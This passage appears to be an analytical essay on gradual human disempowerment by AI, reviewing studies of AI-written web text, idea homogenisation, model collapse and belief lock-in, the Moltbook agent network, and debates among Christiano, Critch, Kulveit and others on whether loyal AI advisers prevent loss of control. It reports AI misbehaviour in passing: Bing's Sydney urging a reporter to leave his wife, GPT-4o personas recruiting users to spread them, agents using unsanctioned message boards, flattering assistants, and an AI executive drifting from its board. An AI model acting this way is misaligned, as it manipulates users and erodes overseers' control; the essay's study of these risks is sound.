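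Evidence about any of these processes may show that culture has changed, that it has become less varied, or that people have less influence over it. Only a lasting loss of influence is disempowerment. The ancient game of Go changed without players losing influence over it. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that human players found bizarre. Professional players' decisions had hardly improved since 1950, but they improved quickly afterwards. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and also developed new ones that neither earlier players nor AlphaGo had used. They had more ideas to choose from and still decided what to play.

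### How much of the web machines write

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current estimate of how much online text comes from AI. The researchers took 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and tested them with programs that detect AI writing. They used pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, to estimate how often the programs wrongly flag human writing. In August 2026, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and then by 8.1 points a year.

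AI text appeared on 33 per cent of pages only in English and 17 per cent of pages with no English. The share was almost 30 per cent on .com sites but only about 6 per cent on American government and university sites. Among the sites with the fewest links from other sites, a group that includes dog-walking services and hair salons, 27.5 per cent of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6 per cent in the most-linked group. Someone who followed links at random would spend about 30 per cent of their time on the most-linked group, though it has only about 4 per cent of the pages. People therefore probably read less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

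This is good evidence that the content of the web has changed, but it doesn't show who decided what the pages would say. The figure counts both a salon owner who has a chatbot tidy her price list and a site that publishes invented articles all day. It also doesn't measure the machine share of transmission from the recipe model, because most of what people learn from one another never appears on a web page.

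### Whether AI makes ideas more alike

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed short stories along chains of contributors. The first contributor planned a story, the second wrote it, and others then reviewed and revised it twice. Some chains had only people, some had only copies of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, and in the rest people did one of the jobs and AI did the others. Altogether, 333 people contributed to the stories, and 227 others rated them without knowing who had written them.

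The all-AI stories scored higher for creativity, averaging 5.10 out of 7 against 4.35 for the all-human stories, but they were much more alike. For one prompt, two AI chains invented a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. Given the same prompt, one human chain wrote about an AI happily waking up, and another wrote about scientists who fear that an AI will wake up.

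Li and colleagues measured variety by comparing the meanings of stories written for the same prompt. A score of 0 would mean the stories were identical.

| What people did | Variety of the stories |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.53 |
| Both revisions | 0.40 |
| The plan | 0.36 |
| The first draft | 0.28 |
| Both reviews | 0.21 |
| Nothing | 0.19 |

(The first and last figures average all versions of the stories, and the others are for final versions.)

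When a human reviewer commented on every draft before the AI revised it, the final stories were no more varied, statistically, than those that no person had touched. Li and colleagues think the AI revisers mostly disregarded the comments, although they analysed individual edits only in the all-human and all-AI chains. People who wrote a short plan before the AI started had much more effect, and most of that effect survived two rounds of AI revision. If people leave the writing of culture to AI and only comment on drafts, they may lose more influence than they expect. Variety is only an indirect measure of influence, though, since a reviewer who liked a draft would have had no reason to ask for changes.

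*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes several studies from 2024 that also found that AI reduces variety. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from AI made individual stories more creative but more similar to one another. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT also produced more similar ideas. Moon, Green and Kushlev found that human essays added roughly two to eight times as much to collective variety as GPT-4's did.

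Training on human approval may be part of the cause. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with one further trained on human feedback. Essays written with the feedback-trained model were more alike. If many people approve of the same sort of answer, a model that learns from their approval will tend to give that sort of answer to everyone.

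These experiments probably exaggerate the effect on culture, because everyone used the same model and received the same few prompts, whereas people outside the laboratory ask for different things. The loss of variety may also be mostly in style, which would still leave people free to disagree about important questions. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that Sourati and colleagues examined 880,000 texts and found that language models made the writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content intact.

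However, when AI changes people's writing style, it can also change the culture their writing reflects. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote short texts, about half of them with GPT-4o suggesting the next few words. The model often suggested pizza or sushi as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite festival. It had not been told to give Western answers, and adding an instruction to give American ones made little difference. Among participants who received suggestions, the model supplied on average 53 per cent of the Indians' text and 42 per cent of the Americans', and the Indians' writing moved towards Western styles.

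The Indian writers could reject any suggestion, and in 64 per cent of their texts they edited at least one. The model also switched to Indian suggestions once a writer had mentioned something Indian, so writers could steer it through what they wrote first, much as the planners of the stories did. Any influence the Indians lost went mostly to other people, whose habits fill the model's training data, which may be unjust but is not a loss of influence by humanity as a whole.

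### What machines pass on

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people keep what they learn from a machine after the machine is gone. Players made ten moves through a network in which each link added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach the most valuable links. People dislike accepting early losses, and only one of the 600 players in the 15 groups without machines discovered the strategy.

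In 15 other groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs that had found the strategy by trial and error. The next four generations were all human. Each player saw the average scores of some players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from and copied that player's moves. In nine of the 15 groups, people were still using the strategy in the final generation. In each generation, between about 30 and 50 per cent of players understood the strategy well enough to describe it in their own words.

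Every player in the last generation of the mixed groups had learnt from a machine, directly or through a chain of other people, and none of the first human players had a line of pupils that lasted. By this measure, human influence disappeared. But people had chosen whom to copy, with about 87 per cent choosing the highest scorer available, and the machine's strategy earned them more points. In the six groups that lost the strategy, the players' chains of teachers still led back to a machine, so learning from a machine's pupils does not necessarily make someone behave like the machine.

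Copying the top scorer was sensible in this experiment because the points were exactly what players wanted. The result would be more alarming if the score had been a poor proxy for what they wanted. People who used the same rule to copy whoever had the most followers or the fastest-growing company could pass on a harmful practice just as faithfully.

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery will last in human culture if people would rarely find it themselves, can easily learn it and can see that it works better. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* describes an earlier experiment in which imitation alone wasn't enough: in 2022, people copied an unintuitive solution from an AI system, but those who learnt from them did not take it up.

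Language models pass on stories as well as strategies. In the story chains run by Li and colleagues, rewording accounted for 44 per cent of what the all-AI chains did to a story's elements. People cut elements (14 per cent) or changed their role in the plot (8 per cent) more often than the AI did. In one human chain, a reviser turned a young man asleep on a bench into an AI waking for the first time. The percentages are approximate because another language model classified the changes. They suggest that AI keeps a plot more faithfully than people do while altering its wording.

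Models can also distort stories in the ways people do. In 2023, Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield had ChatGPT retell stories repeatedly and found that, like people, it tended to keep negative, threatening and stereotypical details. Systems trained on human writing may therefore reconstruct ideas much as human minds do, at least in familiar kinds of story. Jérémy Perez and colleagues reported in 2024 that when models rewrote texts many times, the texts drifted towards certain forms, more strongly when the instructions were loose. A model asked to continue a story has more room to introduce its own tendencies than one asked to rephrase it.

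Some of those habits have reached human speech. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues examined about 280,000 academic talks and similar videos on YouTube in 2024 and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write, so the words may not all have entered their everyday speech. Either way, the study shows a change in vocabulary, and this change does not make anyone less able to decide what to talk about. Speakers have long picked up words from newspapers and television.

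### What machines choose for people

Software chose what people saw long before it could write. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that recommendation systems affect which ideas people encounter, though they add none of their own. On Twitter, now X, suggestions of whom to follow mainly benefited users who were already popular. Software that maximises clicks and comments can also favour emotional or moralising posts, and writers then produce more of them to be seen.

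It is less certain that recommendation systems isolate people among those who already agree with them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, list randomised trials that found this effect and other studies that did not, and note that systematic reviews have reached no firm conclusion. Researchers have studied recommendation systems for much longer than chatbots, so the effects of chatbots on selection may also take years to establish.

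AI-written answers could have a larger effect than rankings because they leave the reader fewer sources to compare. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to a Google results page with an AI summary, and in 15 per cent of visits to one without. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of question that trigger a summary. In a 2024 experiment, Nikhil Sharma and colleagues found that people who searched by chatting with a language model asked more one-sided questions than people who used ordinary web search. The effect was stronger when the model's answers supported their opinion.

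These studies show that AI changes what people look at. It can also change which wording is selected: in tests, language models favoured machine-written product descriptions, and search programs favoured machine-written passages. To show that people have lost influence over selection, a study would have to find a variant that machines favour and people reject, and show that it spreads anyway. None of these studies did that. For example, readers who skip the search results may be satisfied with the AI summary, and they can still scroll past it.

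### When the output returns

As AI produces more of the web, it also produces more of the text that developers use to train new models. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes research on "model collapse" by Shumailov and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that when models are trained on the output of earlier models, each generation represents the original data less accurately. Rare features of the data tend to disappear first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found that models can avoid collapse if developers add machine text to the human text instead of replacing the human text with it.

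A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why continued human writing matters so much. Suppose an unusual idea appears in a share $p$ of human texts. A model mentions the idea only $r$ times as often as its training data did, where $r$ is below 1 because models favour what is common. If a fraction $h$ of each new training set is human, the idea's share of the training data settles at

$$x^* = \frac{hp}{1-(1-h)r}.$$

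Suppose $r$ is one half. In August 2026, 76 per cent of the text on the web was human, if every page with any AI text is counted as machine-written. At that level, the idea keeps about 86 per cent of its original share. If only 25 per cent of the text is human, it keeps 40 per cent. It disappears only if people stop contributing altogether. Developers can also filter or reweight their data, so the share of AI text in training may differ from its share on the web.

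The calculation assumes that people keep expressing the idea as often as before, but they may not if they increasingly learn from the models. Qiu and colleagues examine this larger loop, in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added confidence and then learn from the people they have influenced.

In their mathematical model, $N-1$ people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes private measurements, tells the AI their current estimate and hears back a combination of everybody's. People treat this answer as independent evidence although it already contains their own opinion, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI gives to each person's opinion, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the AI's. One trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence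 by

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

If this number is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from new measurements grows only linearly. Early errors therefore outweigh later evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer, though the theorem doesn't establish how wrong. With 100 people, this happens whenever both weights are above 0.1.

With millions of users, that threshold looks easy to cross only if the weight the AI gives each person stays the same as the number of users grows. If the AI instead divides a fixed total weight $\Lambda$ among them, the condition becomes $\Lambda\lambda_2 > 1$, which does not depend on the number of users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

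The model suggests that open discussion may not solve the problem. If people talked to one another as well as to the AI and made the same mistake about where opinions came from, they would count the same evidence even more times. To avoid this, they would need to know which opinions shared a source, and they might not learn that even through a completely honest channel.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their views on topics such as population decline. Over 200 rounds their views converged, usually near one extreme. The same model also played the authority, so the convergence may partly reflect the model's tendencies.

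Their evidence from real users is weaker. They analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models on a third-party website, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what the users wrote. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. It also turned downwards at all three of the site's switches to a newer model version that they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

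People may have begun to use the new versions for different tasks, and what they type into a chatbot is a poor guide to everything they believe. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and at most it shows reduced variety. A loss that later evidence cannot reverse appears only in the mathematical model, and real people could still end such a loss by trusting the AI less.

### Culture among machines

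Some cultural variants seem to originate with machines. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft quickly restricted it, but transcripts and news articles had already spread across the web. Later models could imitate Sydney, apparently because their training data included such accounts. The persona survived the restrictions only because people found it fascinating enough to write about. Kulveit and his co-authors are right that a model's output can influence later models, though in this case people did much of the selecting.

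In 2025, Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* described chatbot personas that talked about spirals, awakening and the rights of AI. Many had appeared that spring in conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Users posted manifestos online on the personas' behalf, along with prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chats, sometimes with another company's model. Some of the posts seemed meant to end up in the training data of future systems.

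These personas spread by recruiting people and depended on them to do the copying. Lopez's collection of posts cannot show how many users were involved or how many of them would have written something similar without a chatbot. Some may well have experienced the kind of situational disempowerment that researchers found in conversations with Claude. At the level of society, people kept control. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, protests from attached users persuaded the company to bring it back for paying customers, but it removed the model from ChatGPT the following February.

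The largest public experiment in machine culture has been Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that resembles Reddit and opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote through a programming interface while people watch. More than two million agents had registered by the time of *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). They wrote about their tasks, being observed and the person each called "my human".

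*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of these agents for a month. They responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others, which looks like culture in the ordinary sense. But they kept poorly to their declared personas and seldom held a real dialogue. Attention was also very unequal. According to a study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), a tenth of the posts received almost 97 per cent of the upvotes. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the agents were thinly imitating human forums or had a social life unlike that of humans.

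Nobody can tell from a post alone whether an agent or a person thought of it. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* treats Moltbook as a society in which no human users take part. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) more carefully notes that the site limits people only at its interface and that agents "may" operate autonomously. An owner can tell an agent what to post. Soon after Moltbook's launch, the security company Wiz found an exposed database containing 1.5 million access keys that would have let anybody post as any agent. Wiz also found only about 17,000 human owners behind the registered agents.

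*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate the two influences by estimating how much of the activity was autonomous at different times and by tracing the agents' myths to their origins. Until such methods have proved reliable, a viral post in which an agent founds a religion is poor evidence of what agents do when left alone. Even if agents had written every word unprompted, Moltbook would show new cultural content and not a loss of human influence. People configured the agents, paid to run them, and owned the site, which Meta bought in March 2026.

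The unsanctioned message boards that OpenAI's agents used in 2026 come closer to a practice outside human control. But they would count as machine culture only if the agents learnt the practice from one another. If each agent learnt it separately because the same training rewarded it, then the training caused it, and the developer could change the training without having to change a culture.

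## Whether faithful AI assistants would remove the problem

Developers could try to build an AI system that is on its user's side. Suppose they succeeded, and every person had an AI adviser as capable as the systems around it. The adviser would tell the truth and serve what the person would want after learning the facts and thinking them over. Bob's adviser would tell him which of Alice's messages were misleading and what they left out. A shareholder's adviser would read the company's records and explain what the company was doing. Officials in rival countries would learn that they were heading for the same disaster, and their advisers could draft a treaty to prevent it.

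If faithful AI assistants removed the problem, gradual disempowerment would be one more result of failing to align AI rather than a separate danger, and solving alignment would solve it too. Christiano broadly takes this view. It is consistent with his essay *What failure looks like*, because the AI systems in both parts pursue something other than what people want.

### Where an aligned firm would go wrong

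In the comments on Critch's 2021 essay, Christiano asked at what point a company whose AI systems served its shareholders would start to harm them. He argued that such a company would also automate completely, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, so it would not fall behind. Competition might force it to reinvest nearly everything it earned, but would not determine what eventually happened to the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, the AI system in charge would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for the factories. Christiano also asked why the AI system wouldn't explain the situation to the board.

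Critch answered that the board would have given up those conversations. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. Even if it warns that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, partly because of competition law.

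He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He pointed out that 0.9999 is very close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. The comparison applies only if small errors accumulate uncorrected, and a faithful adviser's job would be to correct them.

Christiano would not call Critch's chief executive aligned. He sees a system that keeps its owners content with each decision while moving ever further from what they want as a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. The two disagree partly about what "aligned" means, but their more important disagreement is about how much a company would lose by staying loyal to people.

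Christiano thinks it would lose very little. Suppose the average saver reinvests 99 per cent of their income and one person reinvests only 95 per cent, spending the rest on living well. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this person's share of the world's wealth would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the loss is smaller still, because the person keeps

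$$10{,}000^{\,0.95/0.99\,-\,1} \approx 0.69$$

of their original share. Keeping people safe and comfortable would probably cost much less than 5 per cent of so large an income.

Critch agreed that supporting people would be cheap in the long run, but he worried about the early years. He imagined two countries that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that cares mainly about efficiency builds fully automated companies, and the country pulls ahead. By the time the other country feels threatened, the first country's leaders can no longer restrain the group, so the second country lets a similar group grow at home. No single step is big enough to make the two countries' leaders cooperate. The AI systems in this story do what their users want, but those users care little whether humanity stays in control.

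Christiano asked why such people would outcompete others who cared about human welfare and also invested for the future. Critch replied that organisations with one simple aim cooperate easily, and that the quickest way for anyone else to gain influence is often to copy them or invest in them. Christiano saw no reason why American and Chinese industries would cooperate better than the two countries themselves, because an American manufacturer that gave its best ideas to Chinese competitors would lose business. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. Christiano's argument is stronger on this point, because companies that serve their shareholders could make the same bargain.

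Carl Shulman agreed with him, noting that great powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than imminent extinction. He argued that honest AI advisers would tell leaders that an uncontrolled race would kill them along with everybody else, and that there are few enough leading powers for them to negotiate. Shulman thought reasonably loyal AI would remove most of the risk, although he accepted that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks. Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that competing cultures would give up control step by step until humanity died out this century.

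Honest advisers can also be wrong. Another commenter described well-meaning military AI systems that bargain badly, commit themselves to automatic retaliation, and convince their leaders in good faith that this is safe. Shulman replied that a system powerful enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons should be able to forecast that danger. Leaders might still trust a system with war because it had done well at everything else.

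### Whether aligning each system is enough

Kulveit and colleagues claim that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not prevent gradual disempowerment. They argue that governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies needs its citizens less, even if every AI system in its ministries follows instructions perfectly.

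Their possible remedies nevertheless include AI delegates, which would represent a person's interests faithfully and act fast enough to keep up with the competition that is displacing people. This is consistent with their claim, because a delegate would serve the person it represents, who is seldom its designer. But loyalty alone would not make delegates equal. A pensioner's delegate might have to negotiate with a ministry that has a thousand times as much computing power and no longer needs anything from pensioners.

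*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique from August 2025, considers whether presidents and the heads of AI companies could lose power if they had truthful AI. They would want its advice, and it would warn them if they were losing power. There are only dozens of these leaders, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. As a last resort, they could shelter in bunkers while their AI delegates competed, and then take control of the resources. The author guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

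Even if this is right, people outside the bunkers would have little reason for comfort. The author agrees that a state that no longer needs its citizens' work may neglect them, and thinks the likely result is rule by a few people.

Kulveit replied that even those few have less control than they seem to. In his view, the person nominally in charge of a state or large corporation often serves the institution, and its AI systems will too. If a government's systems instead obeyed the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship, and officials and citizens would fight that. The critic asked why officials would not foresee their own displacement and change the systems' goals. The critic also argued that a system that served the state should pursue the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people.

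Leaders might also give up power knowingly. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines them accepting an offer of wealth and power for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over and does as it pleases. Even if an honest adviser explained every term, they might still accept. The more people accept, the harder it is for others to refuse, because those who refuse have less power in the meantime.

Information by itself also gives ordinary people limited power over governments. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. Other researchers may interpret the findings differently, but more information about each issue would have helped those citizens only if it had also helped them organise.

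Faithful AI advisers might also come too late, after their users have lost much of their bargaining power. An adviser that could help an ordinary person outmanoeuvre a large company would have to be very capable, and AI that capable could probably do most people's jobs.

### Loyal to whom, and to which wishes

So far "faithful" has meant serving a person's considered interests. An assistant that people call loyal might do something else.

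A company could design its AI assistant to serve the company's interests, for example by favouring its products or saying little about laws it opposes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to build the best case for the argument its author rejects, and one of the strongest parts of that case is a scenario in which AI developers find that truthful assistants make them look bad, so they stop offering them on certain subjects. Because the developers don't want to admit this even to themselves, their own staff and owners end up without truthful advice too. The author found this more convincing than expected but still thought it unlikely, because assistants have to be truthful wherever customers can check, which may make them truthful elsewhere, and employees would have strong reasons to keep an honest model for their own use.

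An assistant might instead serve whatever its user wants at the moment, for example by flattering them. Claude's users rated some of the conversations that could disempower them above average. In the discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI system that satisfies the preferences of people who lack wisdom will not create any. Someone may prefer not to question their religion, or not to think too hard about a danger. An assistant that respects those preferences is loyal in one sense, even if its user ends up miserable or dead.

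Byrnes adds that when a choice has both good and bad consequences, people's preferences depend on which ones they have in mind. For example, a board member might ask her AI assistant whether to cancel the monthly meeting with the AI chief executive. If the assistant begins with the sales the company is losing, she will probably cancel the meeting. If it begins with the parts of the business that nobody on the board understands any longer, she may not. Both answers can be true, and before the assistant answered, she had no settled preference for it to follow.

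People may also choose assistants that tell them what they want to hear, much as political leaders have often failed to hire the good advisers available to them. In the critic's strongest version of the argument for gradual disempowerment, most people use AI that plays down the long-term risks. They ignore rigorous studies which find that this AI reasons badly about those risks, and they treat warnings from users of more truthful AI as attacks on their status.

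An assistant that served considered interests would resist such choices, but somebody has to decide what those interests are. Byrnes points out that the wisdom would come from developers, who would choose to give some of a person's preferences more weight than others. The assistant would also deliberately change its users by making them wiser. Users would have less control over it than over an obedient assistant, so its developers would need to get it right the first time. Another participant in that discussion feared that a system that starts from a person's conflicting values and works out their implications could reach almost any conclusion, including terrible ones. He acknowledged that existing AI systems already do much of this, sometimes with surprisingly sane results.

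Such advice can help even if only some people listen. Those who do can save, invest and plan as shrewdly as anyone else, so their values keep some influence over the future. If only one person in a hundred listened, humanity might keep a hundredth of the influence it could have had. That would be a huge loss, but it would not keep growing, and the listeners could try to persuade the rest.

### Everyone informed and everyone worse off

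Perfect advice can still leave people with a collective action problem, in which each person does best by doing something that harms them all. Suppose 100 people each own a company, and each has an adviser that is honest, competent and devoted to the owner's considered interests. Each owner decides how much work to move from people to AI systems, which are also loyal. The more work they move, the more profit they make. But as companies stop employing people, the state depends less on human work and has less reason to protect anybody's rights, including the owners'.

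Let $x_i$ be the share of work that owner $i$ hands over, from 0 to 1, and $\bar x$ the average share across all 100 companies. With invented numbers, the owner's gain is

$$u_i = 5x_i - 10\bar x.$$

An owner who hands over all their work makes a profit of 5 but loses 0.1 because the average rises by one hundredth. Their net gain is 4.9 whatever the other owners do, or 0.49 for each tenth of the work they hand over. But if every owner hands over everything, each ends up with −5, compared with 0 if nobody hands anything over.

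Every adviser can show its client this calculation. If an owner asks whether to delegate more, an honest adviser will say yes, but will add that everybody would be better off with a binding agreement not to. A tax of 5 on full delegation would be enough to stop it. However, governments might hesitate to introduce one for fear of losing companies to other countries, and they would then face the same dilemma as the owners.

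*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* appeals to repetition at this point. Owners who face the choice every year can agree to hold back, and threaten to delegate fully for ever if anyone breaks the agreement. Suppose each year matters to them 90 per cent as much as the one before. An owner who cheats for $k$ years before the others notice comes out ahead if

$$4.9\,(1-0.9^k) > 5 \times 0.9^k,$$

which first happens when $k$ is 7. The agreement can therefore hold if the others discover cheating within six years, and if the cheat has not by then gained a lead that they can't recover.

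Countries could find it hard to work out whether and how to cooperate. In the critic's account, one country's AI cannot confirm that another's will keep a promise without inspecting its code and training data. The second country refuses because the inspecting AI, which nobody has verified either, might pass secrets home. Even countries that trust each other have to agree on how to divide the benefits of cooperating, and no division is obviously correct.

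The size of the danger also matters. If $H$ replaces the 10 in the formula, where $H$ is the harm to each owner when everyone delegates completely, then delegating benefits an owner only while $H/100$ is less than 5. If $H$ is above 500, as it might be if complete delegation would kill the owners, each of them holds back out of self-interest, without any agreement. With three owners instead of 100, any $H$ above 15 is enough. Shulman made roughly this point about great powers, comparing their position to avoiding nuclear war. When the harm is milder or more people are deciding, the situation looks more like climate change, where governments have had detailed scientific warnings for decades and have still done less than the warnings justify.

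The formula assumes that harm rises steadily, which may make self-restraint look easier than it is. If harm began only once the average passed some threshold, one owner's restraint would rarely make a difference, and even a deadly outcome might deter nobody. If owners were unsure where the threshold was, the risk would still deter them somewhat.

Christiano could object that work done by loyal AI isn't a loss of control, so $H$ should be close to zero. He may well be right about the owner's control over the company. But the harm in the example comes from a government that needs people less, and one owner's loyal AI cannot prevent the other 99 owners from contributing to that harm.

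### Which arguments each kind of loyalty defeats

The table assumes that the AI systems running companies and armies are loyal in the same way as people's personal assistants.

| Whom the AI systems serve | Christiano's Part I | Christiano's Part II | Critch's production web | *Gradual Disempowerment* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their makers | Stands | Fails | Stands | Stands |
| Users' present wishes | Stands | Fails | Stands | Stands |
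| Users' considered interests, with agreements that people can enforce | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Users' considered interests, without such agreements | Fails | Fails | Stands where rivalry drives it | Stands for the economy and the state |

Part II's argument fails if all AI systems are faithful, because it depends on systems that seek influence for themselves. If personal assistants were loyal but the systems running an army were not, the argument would still hold unless the assistants could detect the military systems' aims.

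When AI systems serve their makers, the makers keep their power. Most people could still lose theirs in the ways that Part I and Kulveit and colleagues describe, but a few humans would rule.

If AI assistants serve people's present wishes, the argument in Part I still holds, because approval is one of the proxies that fail in it. Such assistants would also give the boards Critch describes the speed they ask for. An assistant that served people's considered interests would give Bob the honest help that Part I assumes he lacks, so Part I's argument would fail whether or not people can enforce agreements.

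Without enforceable agreements, governments can still compete to attract companies, as they do in one version of the production web, though probably not to the point of extinction if leaders can see it coming. Culture is harder to classify. Faithful assistants would give people a chance to reject ideas that harm them, but a custom can trap even people who understand it well, as foot-binding did. Assistants could help people find and keep the kind of mutual promises that ended foot-binding.

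## Whether people could lose culture while keeping the economy and the state

Kulveit and colleagues hold that the economy, culture and the state could each stop serving people even if the other two still did. On this view, people could keep their savings, their votes and honest AI assistants while machines came to decide which ideas spread. But they also argue that the losses would reinforce one another. If so, a loss that began in culture might soon spread to the economy and the state.

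### How a loss in one system spreads

People have often used one social system to correct another. Nineteenth-century campaigners turned opinion against slavery and child labour until parliaments acted, and the new laws changed how businesses made money. Kulveit and his co-authors accept that this can work, but they point out that influence between systems can work for or against human values. A mill owner can buy a newspaper, just as a trade union can found one. They expect economic power to shape culture and politics, and cultural changes to alter how people spend and vote. If more of the money and advice comes from systems that don't need people, harm in one part of society will spread to the others.

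Using one system to protect another also makes people depend more on the system that protects them. Suppose wages disappear and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People who once relied on both employers and the state would then rely on the state alone, and a bad government could do them far more harm. In his exchange with the critic who wrote *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit made the same point about living on investments, because owners need a state that enforces their property rights. The critic answered that property already depends completely on the state. That is true, but a government that ruins its citizens today also loses their taxes and their work, and a government that got its revenue from AI would not.

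In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that people he talks to keep answering doubts about one system by appealing to another. When he says that automation will weaken people's economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute the proceeds. If he doubts that the state will still care about people, they appeal to culture and democratic institutions, and if he doubts culture, they go back to the economy or the government. He finds each answer reasonable by itself, but he objects that the same declining need for people weakens all three systems at once.

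The chance that culture, the economy and the state all fail people can depend heavily on whether their failures are linked. If each has a 1 in 5 chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 125. If they always fail together, the chance is 1 in 5. The true figure would presumably lie between these two, but nobody knows where.

Kulveit's complaint can also apply to his own paper. The critic found only one reason in its chapter on culture why people would stop being the main consumers of culture, which was the earlier conclusion that they would lose their economic power. If people keep most of the money, they still account for most of the demand for songs, stories and advice. An argument that they could lose culture alone therefore needs a reason other than people becoming poor.

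### If culture stayed with people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice and stop their gradual disempowerment because pressure in one system spreads to the others. Automated companies can spend their gains on influencing officials and the public. States that no longer depend on their citizens may gain new power over culture and behaviour from AI, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

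The removal test takes culture out of this answer by assuming that it stays as responsive to people as it is now. Companies could still lobby officials, but they could not count on persuading the public. States would still need people less, and each country would still fear falling behind its rivals. These obstacles could be enough to stop people late in the process, when strikes would no longer disrupt anything and machines did the work of soldiers. They look weaker in the early years, when governments still depend on people who can see where automation is leading and dislike it.

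The critic expects people to use those years to resist, because a gradual danger lets them learn as they go and they may have powerful AI to help them. If everyone were heading for absolute disempowerment, they would all have a strong reason to prevent it. Without its claim about culture, the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends mostly on rivalry between countries to explain why early resistance fails. Rivalry may be enough to explain this, but the argument could then fail if governments reached agreements with each other.

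Keeping every communication channel accurate while letting culture drift would help less, because people could know all the facts about their declining influence and still gradually stop minding it.

### Beginning, going far and lasting

People could begin to lose influence over culture while the economy and the state still respond to them. Whether that loss could go far under those conditions, and whether it could become permanent, are separate questions.

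People could plausibly begin to lose culture while keeping the economy and the state. Software already writes part of the web and chooses much of what people see, while people still earn wages and hold public office. Sahoo calls culture the "entry point" of a spiral in which distorted values lead to distorted politics, then to poor regulation of the economy and faster adoption of AI, which distorts values further. He says this is no longer speculative, because recommendation algorithms have radicalised political debate and shifted elections. That is more than researchers have established. Studies of machine culture have so far shown changes in wording, variety and attention, but not that people have lost the ability to reverse them.

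The cultural drift could go far only if it continued even though people could pay for something else or pass a law against it. For it to be permanent, those people would also have to remain unable or unwilling to reverse it.

### Money, law and taste

People who control money and law can support a culture by funding human writers, banning products that exploit children, and rebuilding schools or customs that have decayed. In 1996, France began requiring radio stations to play a minimum share of French-language songs, 40 per cent for most stations, because it didn't want English-language pop to crowd them out.

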